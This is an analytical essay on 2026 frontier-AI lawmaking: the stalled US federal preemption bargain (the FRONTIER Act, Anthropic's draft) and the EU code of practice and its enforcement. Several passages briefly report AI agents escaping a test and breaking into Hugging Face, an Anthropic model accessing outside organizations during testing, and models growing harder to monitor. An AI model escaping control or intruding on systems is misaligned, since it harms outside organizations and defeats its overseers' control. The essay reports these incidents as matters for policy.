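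## Why has Congress not yet reached a frontier AI bargain?

OpenAI warned Massachusetts about fragmented oversight, the problem that federal preemption would solve. Developers want one set of rules, and safety advocates want national duties that a federal agency can enforce, so each side could offer the other something. Members of Congress drafted several versions of this exchange during 2026, but Congress had enacted none of them by early December.

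### The privacy bill of 2022

Congress had failed at a similar trade before. In July 2022 a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act 53 to 2, but the full House never voted on it. The bill would have limited the personal data companies could collect and eventually let people sue companies that broke the rules. In exchange, it would have overridden most state privacy laws.

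California already had a strong privacy law and an agency to enforce it. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco, said the federal bill did not guarantee the same protections. Senator Maria Cantwell, then chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement was too weak. Pelosi controlled the House schedule and Cantwell controlled the committee, so either of them could stop the bill.

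The earlier worked example shows why a strong state law makes a federal deal harder. The consumer group accepted a fraud rule of strictness 4 because it expected only 2 without a deal. If state law already gave the group 5, it would refuse that rule, leaving only deals between 5 and industry's limit of 6. People in states with no privacy law would have gained from a rule of 4, but they did not control the House schedule.

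A bargain on frontier AI ought to be easier to reach, because the laws in California, New York and Illinois are similar and their requirements are fairly light. Congress could match them without requiring much more of developers. But most preemption proposals have covered more state laws than those three.

### Preemption for nothing, or for child safety

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with Senator Ted Cruz that included a limited exemption for child-safety laws, then abandoned it. She said Congress should first pass the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy law. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the moratorium would have replaced state AI laws with "essentially nothing".

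Blackburn's objection pointed to another possible trade, in which Congress would pass online child-safety bills in return for preemption. In March 2026 she released her own draft, the Trump America AI Act, which would override at least some state AI laws, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

A child-safety trade might be easier to pass, since many more voters worry about their children than about engineered pathogens, but it could leave out frontier safety entirely. That outcome would resemble the case in the worked example where the consumer group puts no value on precaution, except that the states would also lose some of their power to act.

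### The June draft

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. Federally licensed auditors would judge whether developers were managing catastrophic risks well enough. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would get $100 million a year and broad power to write the detailed rules.

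In return, the draft barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a document in which Trahan's office said the three state frontier laws would be "federalized". The document also listed a California law on training-data summaries and part of another on watermarks, so even by the sponsors' account, the preemption went beyond frontier safety.

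Bullock considered this the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its preemption made it harmful on balance. He saw the federal rulemaking power as its main advantage over state law. In Illinois, developers will pay their auditors and no agency has explicit power to set detailed standards, so he expected auditors to compete to cause the least trouble. California can't do much about a vague safety framework either. Bullock's example is xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a cursory one.

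He objected that nobody knew how far the preemption went. No earlier preemption law had used the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts had no precedent for it. He thought most of the AI safety community would support the draft, or at least stay neutral, if it clearly displaced only the three frontier laws.

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed parts of the draft. Brad Carson's organization, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Carson said the draft would turn the existing floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling.

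The draft also covered schools, workers, research computing and cybersecurity. Linked concessions helped hold the 1976 copyright act together, but two legislators assembled the AI package before offering it for comment, so few of the affected groups had an agreement to defend.

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI published a federal blueprint on June 2. It would require the government to evaluate frontier models before release, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluators could not block a release. If they missed their deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

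An understaffed agency would therefore suit a developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny. If preemption were suspended whenever the agency missed a deadline, understaffing would work against that developer. The Institute also questions the plan to create a new industry of private assessors. It thinks government assessment could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers.

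The blueprint did make a real concession by keeping developers liable for severe harms, without a blanket safe harbor. That would give them a reason to take a bad evaluation seriously even if they were free to ignore it. But a lawsuit comes only after the harm, and it may be worth little if the damage exceeds what the company can pay.

### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier safety part of their draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. That week, the public had learned that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

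The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents. A developer that, over three years, has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI must also publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also hire a licensed evaluator. At least every six months, the evaluator reports on whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, including for models that only its staff use.

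The spending test covers companies that the June draft would have missed. Safe Superintelligence has a large research budget but no product, so a test of revenue alone would have exempted it. Under the July bill, it would have to report on its models and incidents if it trained a model above the computing threshold.

The sponsors had also listened to complaints about preemption. States would lose power over disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside evaluation of that risk, and incident reporting. They could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect children and apply their general laws to developers. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and could sue developers that broke the federal rules.

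These changes won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the bill, according to Capitol Releases. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of AI, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date.

Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected that the preemption would start immediately, while the market for licensed evaluators would take years to develop. It also objected that the sponsors had removed the three-year sunset when they narrowed the preemption. The bill's timetable supports the first complaint. Large developers would have a year to publish a federal safety framework, and the licensed evaluations would begin a year after the government licensed its first evaluator. California's law already requires a framework, so for up to a year the public could have less protection than before.

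The Commerce Department could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, and the preemption applies to disclosure rules for AI models in general, including those below the threshold. If someone built a dangerous model with less computing power, no federal duty would cover it, and states could not require its developer to disclose catastrophic risks, report incidents or submit to outside evaluation. Congress would have to pass another law to close the gap. This defect is more serious than the missing sunset, although fixing it would take only a few words.

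The July bill also omitted a whistleblower protection that was in the June text, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan published as *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Bullock had already thought the protection was too weak because it covered only employees who reported violations of federal law.

### September in the Senate

In separate Senate negotiations, Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, was working on a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and the majority leader, John Thune. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

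Cantwell, by then the committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the talks. As in the privacy negotiations, she opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak. She also wanted independent testing. By late September the talks had stopped. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill", Cruz said in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Any committee vote would have to wait until the weeks between the November election and the new Congress.

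Celler made the jukebox operators negotiate by threatening them with something worse. Congressional leaders in 2026 did nearly the opposite. On September 15 Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", as Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports. President Trump had called the danger a "hoax" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not expect a vote on any AI bill soon. AI developers therefore had little reason to fear that refusing to negotiate would bring a tougher federal law.

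Supporters of safety legislation were also divided among several bills. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wanted developers to build a "kill switch" into powerful models and wanted to let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. On September 16, Trahan and Representative Don Beyer led a bipartisan appeal for House leaders to act immediately.

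Also in September, opponents blocked a bill to create an AI Safety Board on the same day that AI companies signed a voluntary accord. Companies can usually leave such an accord without penalty, but its existence makes it easier for legislators to argue that a statute can wait. The legislators who wrote the three state frontier laws have called for a stricter agreement, with independent verification, that would slow development until safety research catches up (Office of Sen. Scott Wiener, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*).

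### Anthropic's draft

On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes the text and the criticism of it. The draft borrows much of the FRONTIER Act's structure but gives the government less power.

| | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's draft (October) |
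|---|---|---|
| **Who may stop a model** | The Commerce Secretary, by order | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it |
| **Required showing** | An imminent catastrophic risk; a preliminary finding is enough for up to 45 days | A foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control |
| **Who approves evaluators** | The Commerce Department licenses those that assess the largest developers | Nobody; evaluators register and certify themselves |
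| **Incident reporting** | Developers report within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger; licensed evaluators refer imminent risks within 72 hours | Evaluators report imminent risks within 72 hours |
| **Preemption** | State rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for catastrophic risk; no sunset | State laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

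The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary stop a model first and defend the decision afterwards, while Anthropic's draft would require the government to persuade a judge first. Under the Act, the developer could ask for a hearing within the department, but it could challenge a preliminary order in court only on constitutional grounds. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding.

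Critics disliked both this and the rules for evaluators. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer argued that the draft made a dangerous model much harder to block and set no standards for the people checking it. Bullock predicted that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price, a problem he also saw in the Illinois law. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had supported Anthropic's position in Massachusetts, said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

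Anthropic answered that its wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and told lawmakers it would rewrite that part. Its answer does not address the criticism about evaluators or the court petition. There is a reasonable case for involving a court, because a Secretary could misuse the power to shut down a company's main product, as Anthropic knew from its own experience in June. But a model that has escaped its developer's control could do a great deal of harm while lawyers prepare a petition. Congress could address both problems by letting the Secretary act at once and requiring a judge to confirm the order within a few days.

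Licensing is harder to argue against because the draft lets a developer choose and pay its evaluator, so someone else needs to decide whether the evaluator is competent. Anthropic's position was at least consistent, since it had supported the Illinois audit, which also doesn't require licensed auditors. But Illinois has no agency that could easily run a licensing system, and the federal government could build one.

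### How the alternatives changed

State law gave developers somewhat more reason to want a federal deal as the year went on. Illinois added an audit requirement in July, and Massachusetts was considering whether to require much more frequent evaluations. But developers could still comply with all three enacted laws at modest cost.

The executive branch may have worried them more. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed an order for voluntary reviews of new models, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone, and it did not return until July 1. Bullock notes that the company got no due process and that the government used powers Congress had designed for other purposes. Without a statute, any developer could face the same treatment.

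The FRONTIER Act offers developers some protection from this. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could perhaps avoid that limit by giving another reason, but the limit might still be worth more to a large developer than relief from the fairly light state laws.

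It also makes the bill harder to enact, since Trump would have to sign a law that reduces his own discretion. In September he wrote that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. Having no law suits him. The copyright negotiators did not face a president who had so much to lose from their agreement.

The summer's incidents did not change the minds of the people who controlled the agenda. The Hugging Face attack gave the FRONTIER Act's sponsors a strong argument for their bill. They had already shortened its reporting deadline from the 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours, and it would count theft of a model's weights as an incident even if nobody got hurt, unlike under California law. But Trump and Johnson were still dismissing the danger two months later.

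The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) links the result to a $2.5 trillion fall in technology shares over the following days, so investors may expect tougher regulation. Democrats who disliked the July bill now have less reason to accept it in December, because they could write their own version in January.

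Two proposals on November 19 fit this change. Revised provisions for the FRONTIER Act and an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, would both set a federal floor and leave stricter state laws in place. The July bill and Anthropic's draft would have displaced state rules on frontier safety. The election may have meant that developers would have to concede more than they had offered to get preemption, although critics of the July bill had been pushing in the same direction since the summer.

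A floor settles the dispute that defeated the privacy bill, because no state loses anything. But it also denies developers most of what they were supposed to get. They would have new federal duties, and Massachusetts could still require evaluations every four months. They might accept a floor if it kept the limit on executive action, or if they thought a credible federal law would make other states less eager to legislate.

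Any bill that Congress has not passed will die when the new Congress begins on January 3. Democrats will then control the committees and the schedule, but they will still need Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto their bills. Car makers asked for national standards only once several states were writing different rules. If Massachusetts adopts its stricter evaluations and other states add conflicting requirements, developers will have a much better reason to offer Congress something in return for preemption.

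## What did Europe's drafting process for its code of practice produce?

The European Union passed its AI law before settling the details, while Congress spent 2026 trying to settle both together. The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts binding duties on the developers of the most capable models, and independent experts then wrote a code of practice on how to meet them. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the duties apply either way. OpenAI and Google signed it in 2025, although it normally requires outside evaluation of a new model. In 2026, both companies opposed frequent outside evaluations in Massachusetts.

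### What the AI Act requires

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The article does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable.

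CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that the AI Act works like a product-safety law, relying on European standards bodies to fill in the details. Standards usually take years, but the duties for general-purpose models were due to apply from August 2, 2025. Article 56 therefore called for a code that developers could use in the meantime. If no adequate code had been finished by that date, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, could have written common rules itself. American agencies have a similar fallback when a negotiated rulemaking committee fails to agree.

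### Who wrote the code

In September 2024 the Commission appointed thirteen independent experts to write the code. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and six vice-chairs wrote the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). They were independent of the developers but had views of their own. Bengio is one of the best-known computer scientists to warn that people could lose control of AI, and several of the vice-chairs had worked on AI safety policy.

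About a thousand participants commented on the drafts. They included model developers, small companies, academics, safety experts, copyright holders and civil society groups, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. Because developers would have to follow the code, they also had separate workshops with the chairs.

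In the American copyright talks, once two industries had agreed on a clause, hardly anyone else could change it. In Europe's process, the chairs could keep a clause that every company disliked, but a participant who conceded a point could not be sure of getting anything in return.

Developers still had some leverage because they could refuse to sign. Those that refuse must show that they comply with the Act in some other way, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025) warned that non-signatories may face heightened scrutiny. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organization that promotes responsible AI, expected signatories to face fewer audits and simpler requests for information. These benefits gave companies a reason to accept some duties they disliked, but many would probably have refused to sign and accepted the extra scrutiny if the code had demanded much more than the Act.

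### From the first draft to the final text

The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The Commission published the final text on July 10, 2025, about two months late.

| | First draft (November 2024) | Third draft (March 2025) | Final text (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Outside evaluation** | Independent expert testing, as appropriate | Required before release, with exceptions | Required, with exceptions |
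| **Named systemic risks** | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Cyberattacks; the same weapons; loss of control; manipulation | The same four as the third draft, plus a required search for others |
| **Duties for managing risk** | Performance indicators planned | 16 commitments, no indicators | 10 commitments, no indicators |

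The requirement for outside evaluation became firmer. The earlier wording, "as appropriate", had left developers a lot of room to decide when they needed it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, summarizes the final rule as requiring qualified outside evaluators to assess a model unless the developer has already shown it to be about as safe as an earlier one, or cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. The evaluators must get adequate access, which can include the model's internal activations, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. These requirements go well beyond the Illinois audit.

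The exceptions could turn out to be wide. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains three models of different sizes together. If the developer shows that the largest is safe and protects the smaller two in similar ways, it has much less to prove about the smaller two. That is sensible as long as they are less capable. The exception for developers who search for an evaluator and don't find one is harder to defend, because it gives a developer who doesn't want an evaluator a reason not to look very hard.

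The list of risks that developers had to assess became shorter during drafting. By the third draft, discrimination had moved to a separate, optional list. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that this made it voluntary to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The final text partly addressed their objection by requiring developers to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but developers largely decide for themselves whether they have found any.

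Both sides can cite the Act's definition of systemic risk. It mentions harm to fundamental rights, but it also limits systemic risks to those specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Much weaker systems can also discriminate, so the experts had a legal reason to shorten the list, regardless of what companies told them.

The European Commission's *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the planned performance indicators, which might have given regulators something to check, as the federal energy test did for refrigerators. It is hard to say how much this weakened the code, since nobody had an accepted measure of these risks and developers can easily satisfy a bad indicator. The later reduction from 16 commitments to 10 matters less, because the experts mostly merged them.

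The final text also limits release, which none of the three enacted American laws does. A developer must decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable. Unlike the release limits that the governors of California and New York refused, the European limit leaves the first judgment to the developer, although the regulator can see and question the safety framework.

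The code requires developers to publish less than California does but to report more incidents. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that signatories publish summaries of their frameworks only when that is needed to reduce risks. A developer must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and the theft of a model's weights within five, even if the theft injures nobody.

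### Complaints from both sides

On April 30, 2025, two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, accused the Commission of giving technology companies privileged access. They used lobbying papers and interviews with insiders to argue that companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and had "weakened the rules around advanced AI", as Euronews (2025) reported. They particularly objected to the developers' workshops, because other participants had much less contact with the chairs. The European Writers' Council, which had taken part in the process, supported the complaint in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025).

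In June the two campaign groups also prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. They claimed that consultancies helping the Commission with the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*).

Companies made the opposite complaint. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The US government also wrote to the Commission objecting to the code. In July, Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the final text created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

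The campaigners showed that developers had better access, but not how much that access changed the text. The loss of the indicators and the shorter list of risks fit their account, but the requirement for outside evaluation does not. It became firmer during the same months, although it was one of the duties companies had most reason to resist.

Meta's objection also has some merit on outside evaluation. The Act's introductory text mentions "internal or independent external testing", while the code normally requires external testing. But developers that think the Act requires less than the code does can decline to sign and make that case to the regulator, as Meta has done.

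In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website, apparently from the chapter's chairs, the drafters acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". They also called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world, though they were judging their own work. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the code was adequate for showing compliance with the Act. This addresses companies' doubts about the code's legal basis but not the complaint about unequal access.

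### Who signed

By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. Many of the others are probably too small for the safety chapter to affect them. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Neither is Meta, so if the experts softened the second draft to persuade it to sign, they did not succeed.

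Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It argued that the rest of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright terms were too broad, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s xAI Signs EU AI Act’s Code of Practice on Safety*. The chapter xAI signed contains the code's most demanding duties as written, but the company may have expected to meet them with little effort, as it later did in California with a cursory framework.

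### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the European market and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in May would be about $1.4 billion, hundreds of times the maximum penalty for a violation in Illinois. For models on the market before August 2025, enforcement begins only in 2027.

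The Commission had only 36 people in the unit that evaluates models when its new powers began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026).

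On August 24 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected developers to have signed the code by then or to have met its three chapters another way. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said some developers did not get a request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Informal dialogue may get answers faster, but outsiders cannot tell what a developer has promised.

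In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' attacks on outside organizations. Besides the Hugging Face attack, an Anthropic model had gained access to three organizations during testing. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

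On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. As of early December, the Commission had not fined anyone under these rules.

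### What independent drafting could change

The best evidence that independent drafting made a difference is a pair of decisions made two months apart. In July 2025, the European experts kept outside evaluation in the code. In September, California's legislators dropped independent audits from SB 53 while trying to satisfy the bill's opponents. Many of the same developers had an interest in both texts, but they could not make the European drafters remove the requirement.

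However, Europe also had a binding statute, which companies would still have to comply with if they rejected the code. Californian legislators were bargaining over whether there would be any law at all. Independent experts drafting a bill there might have faced the same pressure, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of who did the drafting from the effect of already having a statute.

The code also left open what its commitments mean in practice. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis of a single commitment, on who within a company is responsible for which risks. It includes a detailed checklist for dividing up four roles. Signatories also have a task force, chaired by the AI Office, on applying the code consistently. Civil society groups have seats on a separate advisory forum for the whole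 Act, but developers may again have closer access to the people interpreting their duties.

Verification also depends on the regulator. In an open letter to EU leaders, three policy organizations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell warned that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including how much computing power a developer used and what its evaluations found.

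The possible cases against OpenAI and Anthropic may depend on the scope of the Act, which the experts had no power to change. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers doubt that it covers them. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Signatories to the code are supposed to manage risks during development as well as after release, but the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act. If the lawyers are right, the EU's legislators would have to amend the Act to cover accidents like these.

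## Do negotiated AI laws favor established developers?

Developers had better access than anyone else to the people drafting Europe's code, yet its requirement for outside evaluation became firmer. So access alone does not show that a law favors established developers, the companies already leading the field when it was written. A law could favor them by imposing compliance costs that smaller rivals struggle to pay, copying its rules from what the leaders already do, protecting them from lawsuits, or preempting stricter laws.

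The charge that a law favors established developers can also mean either that it helps them against their competitors or that it helps the whole industry at the public's expense. Strict licensing might keep competitors out while making everyone safer, whereas a weak disclosure law might leave the public exposed without hurting any competitor.

### Compliance costs

An audit probably costs a small developer nearly as much as a large one. At the same price, an audit would take about 94 times as large a share of revenue from a company that has just passed the state laws' $500 million revenue threshold as it would from Anthropic, based on Anthropic's May 2026 revenue rate.

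The audit requirement still seems unlikely to keep anyone out. It applies only to a company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. That much computing probably costs tens of millions of dollars or more, and is a much bigger barrier than the auditor's fee.

The timetable is less fair to newcomers. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the Illinois audits begin in January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Companies that were already large when Governor Pritzker signed the law in July 2026 got almost eighteen months to prepare, while one that first qualifies in 2029 will get 90 days. The newer company can anticipate crossing the threshold, and auditors will have had some practice by then. But legislators could easily have given newcomers longer, although this would have left a possibly dangerous model unaudited for a few more months.

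Rules can favor large companies even when industry did not write them. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, after years of objections from technology companies. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside vendors that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. Within a week of the start date, sites had cut their use of vendors for EU visitors by 15 percent. They were more likely to drop small vendors, so market concentration rose by 17 percent, and Google and Facebook gained share. Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except among advertising vendors.

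Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in the Google Play store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the number of new ones. Some of the apps that left may have been misusing personal data, in which case the law worked as intended, but this is less likely to explain the fall in new apps.

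The GDPR covers companies of almost any size, but the frontier AI laws exempt small developers from their main duties and should therefore cause far fewer exits. An exemption cannot prevent the effect seen in the website study, though, where small vendors lost business when their customers dropped them. A bank choosing an AI model might similarly prefer a developer with a published audit to one that is exempt from audits.

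Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 53 and funds a group that opposed the Illinois law, although most start-ups would have few or no obligations under either. But a venture capital firm makes most of its money from the few investments that become very large, and an exemption that ends at $500 million in revenue does not cover those companies. Not all smaller AI companies share the firm's view. Andreas Stuhlmüller, the chief executive of Elicit, endorsed SB 53 in a California State Senate press release, though the law's main duties would probably not have applied to his company.

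### Rules that match what the leaders already do

Legislators largely copied the leading developers' existing practices, as Anthropic pointed out when it endorsed SB 53. The Illinois audits were new, but *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says even these check whether companies comply "with their own standards". The leading developers already had frameworks and the staff to write them, so they started with an advantage.

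These laws give established developers only a small lead, because competitors can read the published frameworks and borrow from them. No state requires a framework to contain much, so the requirement does little to keep competitors out. Most of the harm falls on the public, because the established developers do not have to improve.

Copying could become a barrier to newcomers if a law accepted the leading developers' existing arrangements as proof of compliance. OpenAI asked for something similar in August 2025, when its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Newsom that developers who comply with federal and international frameworks should get a safe harbor from California's rules. The blogger nomadsvagabonds calls the request "regulatory arbitrage" in *The Safe Harbor Trap*. There is a sensible case for not making a company prove the same thing twice, but OpenAI already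 had a testing agreement with the federal government, and a newcomer cannot make a federal agency sign one.

### The Illinois liability bill

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that statutes written for a particular technology "entrench incumbents" and that the best organized companies tend to capture the process. He prefers general law, under which courts make companies pay for the harm they cause. The GDPR studies support his claim about entrenchment but not his claim about capture. His alternative depends on AI companies remaining liable, and an Illinois bill would have changed that.

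Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), in February 2026. The bill defined "critical harms" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by certain crimes a model commits on its own. A developer would not have been liable for such harm, even if it had been careless, unless it had acted intentionally or recklessly. To qualify for this protection, it had to publish a safety protocol, follow it, and publish a report on the model.

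The protection applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or more than $100 million of computing power. If one model above this threshold and one below it had each helped someone make the same biological weapon, the first model's developer might have owed the victims nothing, while the second's would not have had this defense. None of the three state laws that passed favors large developers over small ones so directly.

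A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's code or signing a testing agreement with a federal agency, both of which OpenAI had already done.

OpenAI supported the bill, saying it would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that Anthropic came out against it in April, saying that legislation should not provide a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that a company's state of mind typically does not matter when its activities are highly dangerous. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on stricter liability bills in other states, called the approach "pretty indefensible".

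In May OpenAI disavowed the liability protection. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that the company had been "silent on that provision" and had backed the bill because it moved toward common national standards, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. This explanation is hard to believe given the bill's text, which required the protocol and the report only as conditions for getting the protection. Without the protection, the bill would have required almost nothing of developers. The sponsor had also called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI".

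The Senate sent the bill back to a committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). The day before, it had approved SB 315, which includes audits. So a leading developer did not get the very generous liability rule it had backed. Another leading developer's opposition to the bill probably helped stop it, but experts had told Munis in April that it was unlikely to pass anyway.

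The three enacted laws contain no such protection, but they also do little to help victims. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their acts, and Wilson Sonsini notes that California leaves penalties to its attorney general, although whistleblowers there can sue over retaliation. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* calls liability for catastrophic harm the most controversial provision of SB 1047. Legislators left it out of the bills that passed, and victims must still rely on ordinary law.

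### Preemption

Preempting the state frontier laws would help large developers and hardly anyone else, because only they have major duties under those laws. Supporters of preemption often argue that start-ups cannot follow fifty sets of rules, which is a much better reason to preempt state laws on hiring, pricing or chatbots, since those can apply to small companies. When a proposal covers both kinds of law, the start-ups' difficulties also become a reason to relieve the largest developers of their duties.

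Whether established developers gain overall depends on what Congress requires of them in return. The FRONTIER Act would have reserved its toughest duty, evaluation by a licensed third party, for the largest developers. It would have imposed heavier duties on established developers than any state law has so far, while their smaller competitors would have faced lighter ones.

State laws can also lead to stricter requirements for developers in any federal deal that includes preemption. After the Illinois House passed SB 315, Transformer argued that outside audits had become the minimum for such a deal. The Great American AI Act, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft all included some outside checking. Preemption would help established developers most if Congress passed it before states added more requirements, which may be why its supporters pushed so hard for it in 2025.

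### Research on industry influence

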